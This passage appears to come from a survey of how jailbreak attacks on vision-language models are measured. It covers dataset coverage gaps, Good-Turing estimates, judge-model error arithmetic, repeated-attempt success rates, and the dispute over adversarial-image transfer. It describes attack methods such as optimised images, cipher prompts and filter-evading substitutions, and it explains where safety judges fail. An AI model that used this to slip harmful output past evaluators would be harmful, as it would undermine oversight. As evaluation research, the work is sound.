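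The mix of answers also varies by type of harm. In *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, self-harm had the lowest attack success rate of 17 categories on a loose measure (40.9%) but the highest on a strict one (25.9%). Models tended either to refuse these requests or to give fully usable instructions, and rarely gave partly harmful answers. A dataset with few such answers might therefore represent self-harm well but other categories badly.

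An older audit found that few of the preferred answers in a safety dataset were acceptable. In one section of Anthropic's 2022 Helpful and Harmless dataset, people tried to provoke harmful answers in text conversations and then chose the less harmful of two. The requests covered many subjects, including theft, violence, drugs and privacy. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) labelled about 4,200 of the preferred answers by hand. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a sensible or useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative.

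The dataset covers many harms but has few examples of good responses to them. Models have improved greatly since 2022, so newer datasets may have fewer failed answers. The 43.7% figure comes from a more lasting problem, which is the forced choice between two answers that BeaverTails-V also uses.

### Estimating the share of unseen cases

The audits above look for gaps that someone has already thought of. A statistical estimate can give some idea of how much else is missing. Skorski (2021), in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator*, traces it to the wartime codebreaking of I. J. Good and Alan Turing. If n is the number of cases and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, then

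probability that the next case is of an unseen kind ≈ N₁ / n

Suppose a dataset has 2,000 cases, and 120 kinds of harmful request appear exactly once. If the researchers collected another 100 cases in the same way, an estimated 6% (120/2,000), or about six cases, would be of kinds the dataset lacks.

This works because the next case to arrive is in almost the same position as a case removed at random from the 2,000. Removing a case eliminates its kind from the dataset only if it was the sole example, which is true of 120 cases, or 6%. The next case therefore has about a 6% chance of being of a new kind.

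The estimate doesn't show how many kinds are missing or how harmful they are. The missing 6% could be a few fairly common kinds or thousands of rare ones.

It also assumes that every case is an independent draw from the same source. If that holds, chance variation is not a serious problem in a dataset this large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites a bound showing that, with n cases, the probability that the unseen share exceeds its average across samples of the same size by ε or more is at most e^(−ε²n). For 2,000 cases and an excess of five percentage points, the bound is e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%.

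The Good-Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind, using the share of cases whose kind appears only once. It assumes that cases are sampled at random, which is rarely true of safety datasets because researchers choose how many cases to write for each category. VLJailbreakBench, for example, has 916 requests in 46 subcategories, with at least 12 in each. The estimate is 0% if each subcategory counts as a kind, because none appears only once, and 100% if each request counts as its own kind. Neither figure is a useful measure of the harms that the researchers left out.

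A sensible definition of a kind would fall somewhere between the two, but researchers disagree about where to draw the lines. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) collected attacks on language models from 932 papers. One attack, GCG, appeared under 29 names, so counting names would have split it into 29 kinds. But the paper's taxonomy put 126 image-perturbation attacks into a single kind, which could include attacks that a tester would want to distinguish.

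The estimate fails more seriously against an adversary, who does not choose requests the way the dataset's creators did. The same problem arises in software testing. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes Böhme's proposal to treat program behaviours like species in an ecological survey. When testing has found no errors, the Good–Turing estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input will reveal an error. The bound applies only to inputs generated in the same way. *STADS* (2018) warns that testing tools guided by their earlier results can discover new behaviours in sudden surges, which biases the estimate.

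An attacker also learns from earlier results. In the invented example, only 6% of ordinary new cases would be of unseen kinds, but an attacker who found one such kind that worked could use it in every request. The 6% applies to the collection process and does not limit how often an attacker can use unseen kinds.

### What diversity scores miss

Researchers can also measure how varied a dataset is without sorting it into kinds. A language model converts each request into a vector, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For two vectors a and b, the cosine distance is

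1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine distance between two requests' vectors is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite. A higher average over all pairs means that the requests vary more in meaning.

*A Systematic Review of Open Datasets Used in Text-to-Image (T2I) Gen AI* (Bavalatti, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to eight datasets for models that generate images from text. Generating images is a different task from answering questions about them, so the results are only an analogy for vision-language datasets. A language model relabelled all 119,561 prompts under one taxonomy. About 49% concerned sexual content, no other category of harm exceeded 7.72%, and 25.6% were harmless. Only 1.6% of the prompts were in languages other than English.

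SafeGenExplicit56k, a dataset of descriptions of sexually explicit images, supplied 47% of the prompts. Fewer than 10% of its prompts were harmless. If all its harmful prompts were sexual, sexual content would make up at most about 13% of the other seven datasets combined. The imbalance toward sexual content therefore comes mostly from this one dataset, and would look much smaller if each dataset were weighted equally.

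Bavalatti and colleagues also measured variety in wording by dividing the number of different two-word sequences by the total number. The table compares the two measures for four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Prompts | Average cosine distance | Distinct two-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGenExplicit56k | 55,993 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| MMA Diffusion | 812 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| SneakyPrompt | 200 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
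| LatentGuardCoPro | 46,072 | 0.91 | 0.33 |

MMA Diffusion has the most varied wording of all eight datasets but the second-lowest variety in meaning. Its prompts contain substituted words meant to get past filters, which probably makes their wording unusual even when they have similar meanings. Small datasets also tend to score higher on the wording measure because common phrases have fewer chances to repeat.

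Cosine distance did better here. The three datasets that Bavalatti and colleagues judged to have the least balanced mix of harms got the three lowest scores. But the harmless prompts scored 0.92, higher than any other category or any dataset. Adding harmless prompts on assorted subjects could therefore raise a dataset's diversity score without covering any more harms. Most of the five better-scoring datasets were more than 45% harmless prompts, which may have raised their scores.

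Text embeddings also don't encode the pictures in a vision-language dataset, so two cases with the same question have a distance of zero even if only one picture makes the question dangerous. A model that embeds the image and text together could separate them, but the score would still measure only the variety of the cases present, and a highly varied dataset can contain nothing about a serious harm.

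### Whether completeness is the right aim

One way to address these gaps is to list more categories of risk. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *ForesightSafety Bench* that existing tests concentrate on known hazards, have redundant categories and miss some risks. Their test for language models covers 94 risk dimensions, including self-replication and loss of human control. A list like this can draw attention to neglected risks, but it can include only those that its authors foresee.

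There are good reasons not to aim for completeness. Harm depends on context, as with the VLSBench question about a picture of drugs and syringes, and no dataset can include every context. New attacks also keep appearing. Iyer and colleagues estimate that about 18% of the attacks reported since 2024 have been genuinely new, though they caution that the way they collected attacks may affect this figure.

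On this view, a dataset should concentrate on the harms that are most severe and most likely to arise. Let cₖ be 1 if the dataset represents harm k and 0 if it does not, and let wₖ be the weight given to that harm. Then

weighted coverage = Σ wₖcₖ / Σ wₖ

A harm's weight might be its frequency multiplied by its severity. In the table's invented example, the dataset represents only the first two of three harms.

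| Harm | Requests per 100 | Severity | Weight | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and mild | 90 | 1 | 90 | Yes |
| Occasional and moderate | 9 | 10 | 90 | Yes |
| Rare and catastrophic | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |

The dataset covers 67% of the harms and 99% of the requests, but its weighted coverage is only 15% (180 out of 1,180). If the severity of the rare harm were 100 instead of 1,000, weighted coverage would be 64%.

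Measured coverage in real audits also depends on weighting. Iyer and colleagues sorted attacks on language models into 24 cells by target and technique. Three leading test sets covered at most six cells, or 25%, and none tested attacks meant to disrupt a service. But those six cells contain 409 of the taxonomy's 507 attack types, so counting attack types instead of cells raises coverage to as much as 81%. The true figure is lower because the test sets do not try all 409.

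The choice of weights matters more when a model does better on some kinds of harm than on others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found large differences between kinds of harm in tests that used audio. For physical harm, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of unsafe responses was 28.2 percentage points below its overall rate, while for psychological harm it was 17.2 points above.

The main objection to weighting is that people disagree about the weights. For one dataset in Onuoha and colleagues' audit, local fact-checkers in Kenya graded hateful passages as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous. Their agreement on the Swahili passages was 0.13, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the grades did not match distinctions that people in Kenya make. If trained local annotators can't agree on three grades of hateful speech, weights comparing fraud with self-harm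 will be even harder to defend.

Frequency is easier to define, but weighting by use would count Hausa far less than English, even though Hausa speakers may have the least protection. Past use is also a poor guide to what attackers will try next, and estimates of rare catastrophes are especially uncertain.

An average without explicit weights still assigns weights, because it counts every case equally. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* criticises Anthropic's dataset for lacking severity labels, which means a question about what to write in alphabet soup counts as much as one about a violent crime. Researchers can at least publish their weights, report coverage under several plausible sets of weights, and list the gravest harms separately so that good coverage of common harms doesn't hide missing grave ones.

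## How open-ended responses are judged harmful

A vision-language model answers in free text, so no answer key can list every harmful response to a request. Researchers rely on five main measures: the probability of one chosen harmful response, the absence of refusal phrases, a toxicity score, a grade from a judge model and a human rating. These measures can give conflicting results for the same response. The table shows how two of them would probably score five invented responses to a request for help with fraud.

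| Response | Useful for fraud? | Refusal-phrase check | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, detailed instructions | Yes | Success | Low |
| An apology, then the same instructions | Yes | Failure | Low |
| Agreement, then a refusal in unusual words | No | Success | Low |
| Insults and no instructions | No | Success | High |
| Nonsense | No | Success | Low |

The refusal-phrase check classifies only the first response correctly. The toxicity score classifies the third and fifth correctly but misses both sets of instructions.

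### The probability of a chosen response

The loss that an attacker minimises can also measure the attack's success. A lower loss means the model is more likely to give the responses in the attacker's examples. Researchers can calculate the loss exactly, without sampling answers or choosing a judge.

The loss is flawed because it measures the probability of only one wording of each harmful response. Suppose the target response has a probability of 1%, which gives a loss of 4.6, while other, equally harmful responses have a combined probability of 60%. The model gives a harmful answer 61% of the time, but the high loss makes the attack look like a near failure. Suppose the attacker then changes the image, raising the target's probability to 5% but lowering that of the other harmful responses to 20%. The loss improves to 3.0, even though the model now gives a harmful answer only 25% of the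 time.

A response's probability also falls as it gets longer. If a model gives each token of a 100-token response a probability of 95%, the whole response has a probability of 0.6% and a loss of 5.1. Dividing the loss by the number of tokens corrects for length, but it still doesn't account for other wordings of the same response.

Real experiments show the same mismatch. Schaeffer and colleagues tested an image optimised for one model on three near-copies of that model. The loss fell only slightly, but the judge's scores for harmful and useful answers more than doubled.

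A low loss can also overstate success. In *Exploring Visual Vulnerabilities via Multi-Loss Adversarial Search for Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models*, Hao, Hooi and colleagues (2024) found that the image with the lowest loss often did not have the highest attack success rate. Across different models and kinds of request, some images with a low loss failed while others with a moderately higher loss succeeded. They attribute this to overfitting, where an image can fit the attacker's examples so narrowly that a slightly different request undoes its effect. They identified harmful responses with Beaver-dam-7B, a classifier trained on human judgements, so the finding depends on that classifier's accuracy.

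By contrast, *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports that the success rate rose consistently as the target responses became more probable. Both findings could hold if lowering the loss helps at first but stops helping once the image fits the examples very closely. The loss would then be a reasonable guide during an attack but a poor way to rank finished images.

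### The absence of refusal phrases

A refusal-phrase check searches each response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts every response without one as a successful attack. The check takes little compute, and anyone with the list of phrases can reproduce the result. However, it also counts nonsense, descriptions of the picture and repetitions of the request as successes if they contain no refusal phrase.

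The check can also miss harmful answers that contain a refusal phrase or a warning. About half of the harmful responses that Kumar and colleagues sorted came with a warning. If a tester added cautious phrases to the list to catch more refusals, the check could wrongly count many of these responses as refusals.

Some researchers have judged a response harmful if it begins by agreeing to the request. In *Efficient LLM-Jailbreaking by Introducing Visual Modality* (2024), Niu, Sun and colleagues call this check unreliable because they saw responses that began with agreement and then refused. They used Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, as the judge instead. The check is especially unreliable for attacks that use AdvBench, whose target responses only agree to the request and restate it, so a model could produce the whole target and still give no help.

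### The dispute over whether Niu and colleagues' images transferred

The choice of measure is central to a disagreement about whether adversarial images transfer between models. Niu and colleagues optimised images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that the images also worked on four other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues, whose own images transferred only between closely related models, give several reasons to doubt this.

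The table shows the success rates Niu and colleagues reported on 100 requests they had not used to make the images. They counted three kinds of response as successes.

| Model | Harmful answer to the request | Partly about the request, partly about the image | Request repeated or reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59% | 0% | 0% | 59% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 25% | 15% | 19% | 59% |
| LLaVA | 28% | 0% | 0% | 28% |
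| InstructBLIP | 6% | 17% | 10% | 33% |

mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2 have the same total, but mPLUG-Owl2 gave direct harmful answers more than twice as often. On InstructBLIP, fewer than one in five successes were direct answers. A response that only rewords the request would not meet Schaeffer and colleagues' "harmful-yet-helpful" standard, because it is of no practical use to an attacker.

The two papers also describe the scoring differently. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Niu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a listed refusal phrase, so nonsense would have counted as a success. Niu and colleagues write that they counted irrelevant responses as failures. They could not have sorted responses into the three kinds by checking for phrases alone, so they must have used another method too, but Schaeffer and colleagues could not find a description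 of it.

A more serious problem is that Niu and colleagues did not report a baseline, meaning how often the four models answered the same requests without the optimised image. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the models in their own study often had a baseline of roughly 25%, close to the reported result for LLaVA. The optimised image may therefore have had little or no effect on that model.

They also tested one of the published examples of transfer, in which LLaVA wrote a fake news article about a political candidate. LLaVA wrote a very similar article when given the same prompt without any image, so this example is not an image jailbreak. One example cannot show how many of the other successes would also have occurred without the image.

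Random variation adds to the uncertainty. Many of the success rates that Niu and colleagues compared differed by about 5 percentage points, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues saw rates vary by about 10 points in either direction just from sampling new responses. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. With 100 independent requests and a true rate of 25%, the standard error is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 100) ≈ 4.3 percentage points

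About 95% of measured rates would fall within 8.5 points of the true rate. The totals in the table also combine the results of two images, apparently counting a request as a success if either image worked. The average for a single image was 42% on mPLUG-Owl2, 30% on MiniGPT-v2, 21% on LLaVA and 19% on InstructBLIP.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the optimisation began from harmful pictures, such as a grenade, which could lead a model to discuss the picture and have its response counted as a success. This objection may not apply, because Niu and colleagues describe starting from plain grey for this type of image and using harmful pictures in a separate experiment. The published descriptions alone do not make clear which account matches the code.

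Weng and colleagues independently tested the same attack with better judges on a later model, LLaVA-1.5, and the HarmBench classifier counted 57% of responses as harmful. Their comparison of attacks does not include a rate without an attack, so it does not show how much the attack contributed. All five optimised images they tested on this model scored between 48.5% and 62.5%, which could mean that they all worked or that the model often complied whatever picture it was given. The second explanation is plausible, because LLaVA-1.5 often gave unsafe responses with harmless pictures in Liu and colleagues' tests.

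The later paper by Niu and colleagues uses a safety classifier as the judge, but it mainly studies text attacks on language models, so it does not resolve whether the earlier images transferred. These criticisms show that the published rates are too weak as evidence that transfer succeeded, especially on LLaVA and InstructBLIP, though they do not prove that it failed.

### Toxicity scores

A toxicity classifier scores text for offensive qualities such as insults, profanity and threats. These classifiers are fast and consistent, and they are well suited to judging responses to attacks meant to produce abuse. They are poor at detecting harmful instructions, which can be politely worded.

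Researchers still use toxicity as a main measure of jailbreaks. In *JaiLIP*, Mia and Amini (2025) optimised images on 66 derogatory sentences and tested them with RealToxicityPrompts. The table shows the share of BLIP-2's responses that the Perspective API classifier flagged for each attribute, with an ordinary image and with the JaiLIP image.

| Quality | Ordinary image | JaiLIP image |
|---|---|---|
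| Any of the six below | 33.7% | 69.2% |
| Toxicity | 32.1% | 66.5% |
| Profanity | 24.8% | 52.6% |
| Identity attack | 2.7% | 22.1% |
| Sexually explicit | 10.5% | 19.4% |
| Severe toxicity | 5.0% | 13.8% |
| Threat | 3.6% | 12.3% |

The image clearly made the model's language more offensive. But a third of responses already counted as offensive without the attack, probably because many of the prompts are offensive. Under attack, more than half of responses contained profanity, but the classifier rated only about one in seven as severely toxic. The rate for "any" quality is therefore a poor measure of how serious the harm was.

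A second classifier, Detoxify, gave almost the same overall rate as Perspective API for the JaiLIP image, 69.1%, but much lower rates for the worst responses. It flagged 8.0% of responses as severely toxic and 7.2% as threats, compared with 13.8% and 12.3% for Perspective API.

These figures don't measure how often BLIP-2 would help with a crime. Mia and Amini wanted to measure harm beyond toxic language, so they used GPT-5 to judge the responses in a separate test with 150 questions about transport.

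### Grading with a rubric

A judge model can read the request and the response together and use a rubric to assess the response. One well-known example is StrongREJECT, which Souly and colleagues introduced in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). A refusal scores zero, and other responses score higher the more specific and convincing they are. A response that agrees to help but offers only generalities therefore scores low, although a refusal-phrase check would count it as a full success.

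Azulay and colleagues used a rubric that gives 0 for a refusal, 1 for a misunderstanding, 2 for an attempt that is incomplete, vague or lacks important details, and 3 for a response that is clear, useful and detailed enough to act on. They counted only a 3 as a success. Counting partial answers as well would raise the success rate for Claude Haiku 4.5's image-cipher responses from 13.5% to 17.0%. A partial answer about a dangerous weapon may do more harm than a complete one about a minor offence, so neither cutoff is right for every purpose.

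Judge models can also disagree enough to change which attack appears strongest. Weng and colleagues had both GPT-4 and the HarmBench classifier judge the same responses. The table gives average success rates over six open models.

| Attack | GPT-4 | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | 54.1% | 26.4% |
| FigStep | 51.7% | 25.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| Optimised image, Niu and colleagues | 46.1% | 42.1% |
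| Optimised image, Qi and colleagues, no limit on visible change | 44.1% | 39.8% |

HADES and FigStep were the most successful attacks when GPT-4 judged the responses, but they were far less successful than the optimised images when the classifier did. Switching from GPT-4 to the classifier reduced the measured success of the three attacks that convey meaning through the picture by 43% to 51%, compared with 7% to 12% for all the optimised images that Weng and colleagues tested. HADES also adjusts pixels, so it does not rely only on the picture's meaning.

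A likely reason is that the two kinds of attack produce different kinds of response. FigStep prompts the model to fill in a list, and a model can write a list on the right topic without useful details. GPT-4 may have counted such lists as harmful while the classifier, whose instructions exclude vague answers, did not. Without human ratings of the same responses, it is hard to tell which judge was more accurate.

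### When several judges agree

Azulay and colleagues used three judges, Grok-4.1-Fast, Gemini-3-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, to reduce the effect of any one judge's errors. They took the majority grade. If the judges remained divided or one refused to grade the response, they took the lowest grade, which makes the reported success rates conservative.

All three judges agreed on 3,351 of 3,975 runs, or 84.3%. The table shows where they differed in the other 624.

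| Grades in dispute | Runs | Share of disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding or full compliance | 221 | 35.4% |
| Refusal or misunderstanding | 194 | 31.1% |
| Partial or full compliance | 87 | 13.9% |
| Refusal or partial compliance | 51 | 8.2% |
| Misunderstanding or partial compliance | 47 | 7.5% |
| Refusal or full compliance | 24 | 3.8% |

Misunderstanding was one of the disputed grades in 74% of these cases. The most common dispute was between misunderstanding and full compliance, which are two grades apart, although Azulay and colleagues say most disagreements were between adjacent grades. How this dispute is resolved determines whether the attack counts as a success. The dispute could arise, for example, when the model decodes a picture as the wrong harmful task and then answers that task in detail.

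In 332 runs (8.4%), at least one judge rated the response fully compliant and another did not. How these disagreements are settled could therefore change the average success rate for single responses by at most about 8 percentage points. This is small compared with the largest differences between models, but larger than the gap between GPT-5.2's results on image and text ciphers.

The 84.3% figure measures agreement among the three judges, not their accuracy. If all three fail to recognise the same kind of harm, they will agree on the wrong verdict. This could happen if their developers trained them on similar data or gave them similar definitions of harm. Two of the judges were also models under test, so a misconception that leads one of them to give a harmful answer could also lead it to grade that answer as safe.

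Adding judges helps only if each is usually right and they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each detect 90% of harmful responses. A majority vote will detect 97.2% if their errors are independent, but only 90% if they always miss the same responses. If each judge detects only 30% of responses with a particular kind of harm, a majority vote with independent errors will detect fewer, 21.6%.

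### Human rating

People can follow context and recognise a harmful answer in an unfamiliar form, so researchers often treat human ratings as the standard for checking automatic judges. But rating by hand is slow. Gong and colleagues' main test of FigStep, for example, produced 15,000 responses. Raters may also lack the knowledge to tell whether technical instructions would work.

Human raters also disagree with one another, especially about degrees of harm. In *PAM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues, 2025), people rated how well text responses followed policies on content for children under 13, dietary preferences, cultural norms and medical advice. Their average agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.630, where 1 means identical scores. A small model trained to apply the same policies reached 0.624.

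The model therefore agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with one another. Human ratings of this quality can reveal a bad judge model, but they give little evidence of whether a good one could be better. These policies involve taste and culture, so people might agree more about plainly dangerous instructions. The study did not include images, which can make a user's intention harder to determine.

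Fatehkia and colleagues also argue against reducing every rating to yes or no, because this treats minor and severe violations alike. A graded score lets each developer choose a suitable cutoff. To compare success rates, however, testers need to use the same cutoff or report the full range of grades.

### How a judge's errors change the measured rate

Simple arithmetic shows how much a judge's errors can matter. Let p be the true share of responses that are harmful. Let s be the judge's sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it recognises, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly calls harmful. Then

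observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)·f

The first part counts the harmful responses that the judge recognises, and the second counts its false alarms. Suppose 5% of responses are truly harmful, the judge recognises 90% of them, and it wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses. The observed rate is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, or 9.25%

More than half of the responses the judge flags are harmless, and the observed rate of harmful responses is nearly twice the true rate, even though the judge seems accurate. When harmful responses are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

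If the judge detects another category of harm less reliably, with a sensitivity of 0.3, and the true rate and false-alarm rate are both still 5%, the observed rate is 6.25%. The judge misses 70% of the harmful responses, but false alarms hide most of the resulting drop in the observed rate. At the same sensitivity, a category with a true rate of 17% would have an observed rate of 9.25%, the same as the first category, although its true rate is more than three times as high.

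If testers know s and f, they can work backwards:

p = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

Testers can estimate s and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with careful human ratings on a sample of responses. They would need separate estimates for each category of harm, since a judge can be good at recognising hate speech and poor at recognising fraud. This is difficult when a dataset lacks examples of a harm, because testers then have no responses from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity to it. The same gap in the judge's training data could also have lowered that sensitivity.

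Comparing an attack with a baseline removes some of the error from false alarms. If the judge's sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f are the same with and without the attack, the measured increase is the true increase multiplied by s − f. With a false-alarm rate of 0.05, a true increase of 40 percentage points would appear as 34 points at a sensitivity of 0.9, but only 10 points at a sensitivity of 0.3. Results from Weng and colleagues suggest that s and f may not stay the same, because the responses to some attacks seem to be easier or harder for judges to classify.

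### How repeated attempts change the measured rate

Xu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Jailbreak on Multimodal LLMs*, argue that a yes-or-no label is unsuitable because a model may respond differently to the same input each time. They propose giving each input a jailbreak probability, the chance that the model's response will be harmful. An input that draws a harmful answer three times in ten would have a probability of 0.3, whereas a single trial would label it a success or a failure by chance.

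In the tests by Azulay and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with 15.1% of image-cipher requests on a single attempt. If every request were equally likely to succeed and each attempt were independent, the success rate over five attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.151)⁵ ≈ 55.9%

The reported rate was 40.9%. GPT-5.2 shows the same pattern, with 3.8% on one attempt and 8.2% over five, compared with an expected 17.6%.

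Differences between requests could explain this. Suppose that, of 100 requests, 45 succeed one time in three and the other 55 never do. The average success rate is 15% on one attempt but only 39% over five, because extra attempts cannot help with the 55. The reported rates suggest that some requests were much more likely to succeed than others, so testers cannot reliably calculate a five-attempt rate from a one-attempt average.

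Each of the five attempts used a different encoding of the same request. For riddles, the reported rates for one and five attempts are identical, apparently because a request already counted as a success if any combination of its riddles worked. The one-attempt rates for riddles and ciphers are therefore not comparable, even though they appear under the same heading.

Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, a model that refuses all five attempts has a 22.6% chance of being flagged at least once. Azulay and colleagues' rule of choosing the lowest grade in a dispute reduces this risk. But a tester who uses a single lenient judge and counts an attack as successful if any of many attempts is flagged could report a high success rate for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

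## What a safety score means when the dataset has gaps

Even with a judge that makes no errors, a measured rate of harm describes only the kinds of request in the dataset. Let c be the share of harmful requests in actual use that belong to those kinds, m the measured rate of harmful answers to them, and u the unknown rate for all other harmful requests. Then

true rate = c × m + (1 − c) × u

Suppose the dataset covers 90% of harmful requests and the model gives harmful answers to 2% of those covered requests. They contribute 1.8 percentage points to the model's overall rate of harmful answers. The rate on the uncovered requests could be anything from 0% to 100%, so they contribute between 0 and 10 points, and the overall rate lies between 1.8% and 11.8%.

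The width of this range is always 1 − c, however good the score. At 90% coverage, cutting the measured rate from 2% to 0.2% would lower the upper end only from 11.8% to about 10.2%. Raising coverage to 99% would lower it to about 3%, even with the measured rate still at 2%.

The failure rate on cases a dataset doesn't cover can be far higher than the measured rate, though assuming it is 100% would be extreme. In tests by Hu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B failed to respond safely to 3.6% of SafeBench and 86% of VLSBench after safety training on text alone. If 90% of harmful requests resembled SafeBench and 10% resembled VLSBench, the true failure rate would be about 12%, more than three times the SafeBench rate.

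Nobody knows c exactly. Estimates of the unseen share help only if future requests arrive the same way as those in the dataset.

### No failures in a small sample

The measured rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a limited number of tests. If a model gives harmful answers at a true rate of p, the probability of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

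p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails none of 20 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 14%. For larger samples, the bound is close to 3 divided by the number of tests, so a tester needs about 300 tests without a failure to lower it to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%.

Running only a few tests adds to the uncertainty from missing cases. If a dataset covers 90% of requests and a model has no failures in 20 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate for covered requests is 13.9%. If the model also fails on every uncovered request, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.9 × 13.9% + 10%, or 22.5%. More tests of the same kinds of request would reduce only the 13.9%.

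A combined score can hide how little a tester knows about each category. If a model passes 20 tests in each of ten categories, the bound on its average failure rate is 1.5%, but the bound for any single category is still 14%. The formula is valid only if the tests are independent. Twenty near-duplicates, like many of the bomb requests in AdvBench, provide much less evidence than 20 different requests.

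### Why gaps matter more under attack

In ordinary use, the harm from a gap in the dataset is proportional to how often people happen to send the missing kinds of request, but an attacker can send only those kinds. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of covered requests and 60% of uncovered ones. If the dataset covers 90% of ordinary requests, the overall rate of harmful answers in ordinary use is 7.8%. An attacker who has found an uncovered kind of request succeeds 60% of the time on one attempt and 94% of the time within three, if the attempts are independent.

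Adding the most common missing requests to the dataset and training the model to refuse them might raise coverage to 99%. The rate of harmful responses in ordinary use would fall to about 2.6%, but an attacker using one of the remaining gaps would still succeed 60% of the time.

*AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker needs to succeed only once, so any number of harmful answers above zero could represent nearly the same risk. The paper does not present its benchmark as an assessment of risk. The argument about a single success can go too far, because attacks differ in the effort they take and the severity of the answers they draw. A model that gives a harmful answer after ten attempts is easier to misuse than one that does so after a million, and a harmful answer about a minor offence is not equivalent to one about a weapon. The average success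 rate measures neither effort nor severity.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A model may pass a test of 1,000 requests and still fail when it receives millions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict such failures. Its experiments use only text.

Jones and colleagues estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single response to it will be harmful. This is the same idea as the jailbreak probability that Xu and colleagues proposed. A query that the model nearly always refuses may have a probability of one in 10,000. The forecast uses only the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

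Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability exceeded by only one query in n. The method assumes that, for large n, −log Q(n) falls by the same factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose the top query in 100 draws a harmful response one time in 10,000, and the top query in 1,000 does so one time in 1,000. In base 10, −log Q(n) has then fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of three quarters. Multiplying by three quarters twice more gives 2.25 and then 1.69, so the top query in 100,000 should draw a harmful response about 2% of the time.

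Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the probabilities.

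Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful output, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest probability would exceed one half.

The overall risk of a harmful response can be high even when each query is unlikely to draw one. For example, if 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of drawing a harmful response, the chance that at least one does is 63%.

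The method cannot account for kinds of request that the tester never sampled. It assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecast can fail even when the assumption holds. Suppose one query in 5,000 is of a kind that nearly always draws a harmful response. A sample of 900 has an 84% chance of containing none of these, in which case the ten highest probabilities would not reflect them. Among 90,000 later queries, about 18 would be of that kind.

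Later work makes the first step more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers and then corrects for the steering, which takes fewer samples than waiting for a rare answer to appear. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its estimates could be inputs to the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. Both methods help a tester measure a rare failure on a given query, but the tester still has to supply the query.

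### The MLCommons image test

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, has published two versions of a jailbreak benchmark. Only the first, version 0.5, includes images. Its image test uses MSTS, one of the datasets that Kumar and colleagues found to have no cases on weapons of mass destruction or child sexual exploitation. MSTS has 400 cases, made by pairing each of 200 images with two short texts. MLCommons tested five vision-language models on them.

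The cases cover violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, suicide and self-harm, and a category for everything else. Most involve combined harm, such as when a user shows a bottle of bleach and asks, "Should I drink this?" In every text, the user either asks whether to do something or says they intend to do it, and the judge counts any encouragement as unsafe. A good score is therefore evidence that a model discourages dangerous actions, but not that it would withhold instructions for a crime.

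The judge is given the text, a human-written description of the image, and the model's response, but not the image itself. Goel and colleagues chose this design because earlier tests had shown that many models did not understand the images. Compared with human ratings on the original cases, without an attack, the judge passed 5.5% of unsafe responses and flagged 9.0% of safe ones. For the text test, where the check included attacked prompts, the error rates were 17.1% and 29.7%, so the image judge may also do worse under attack.

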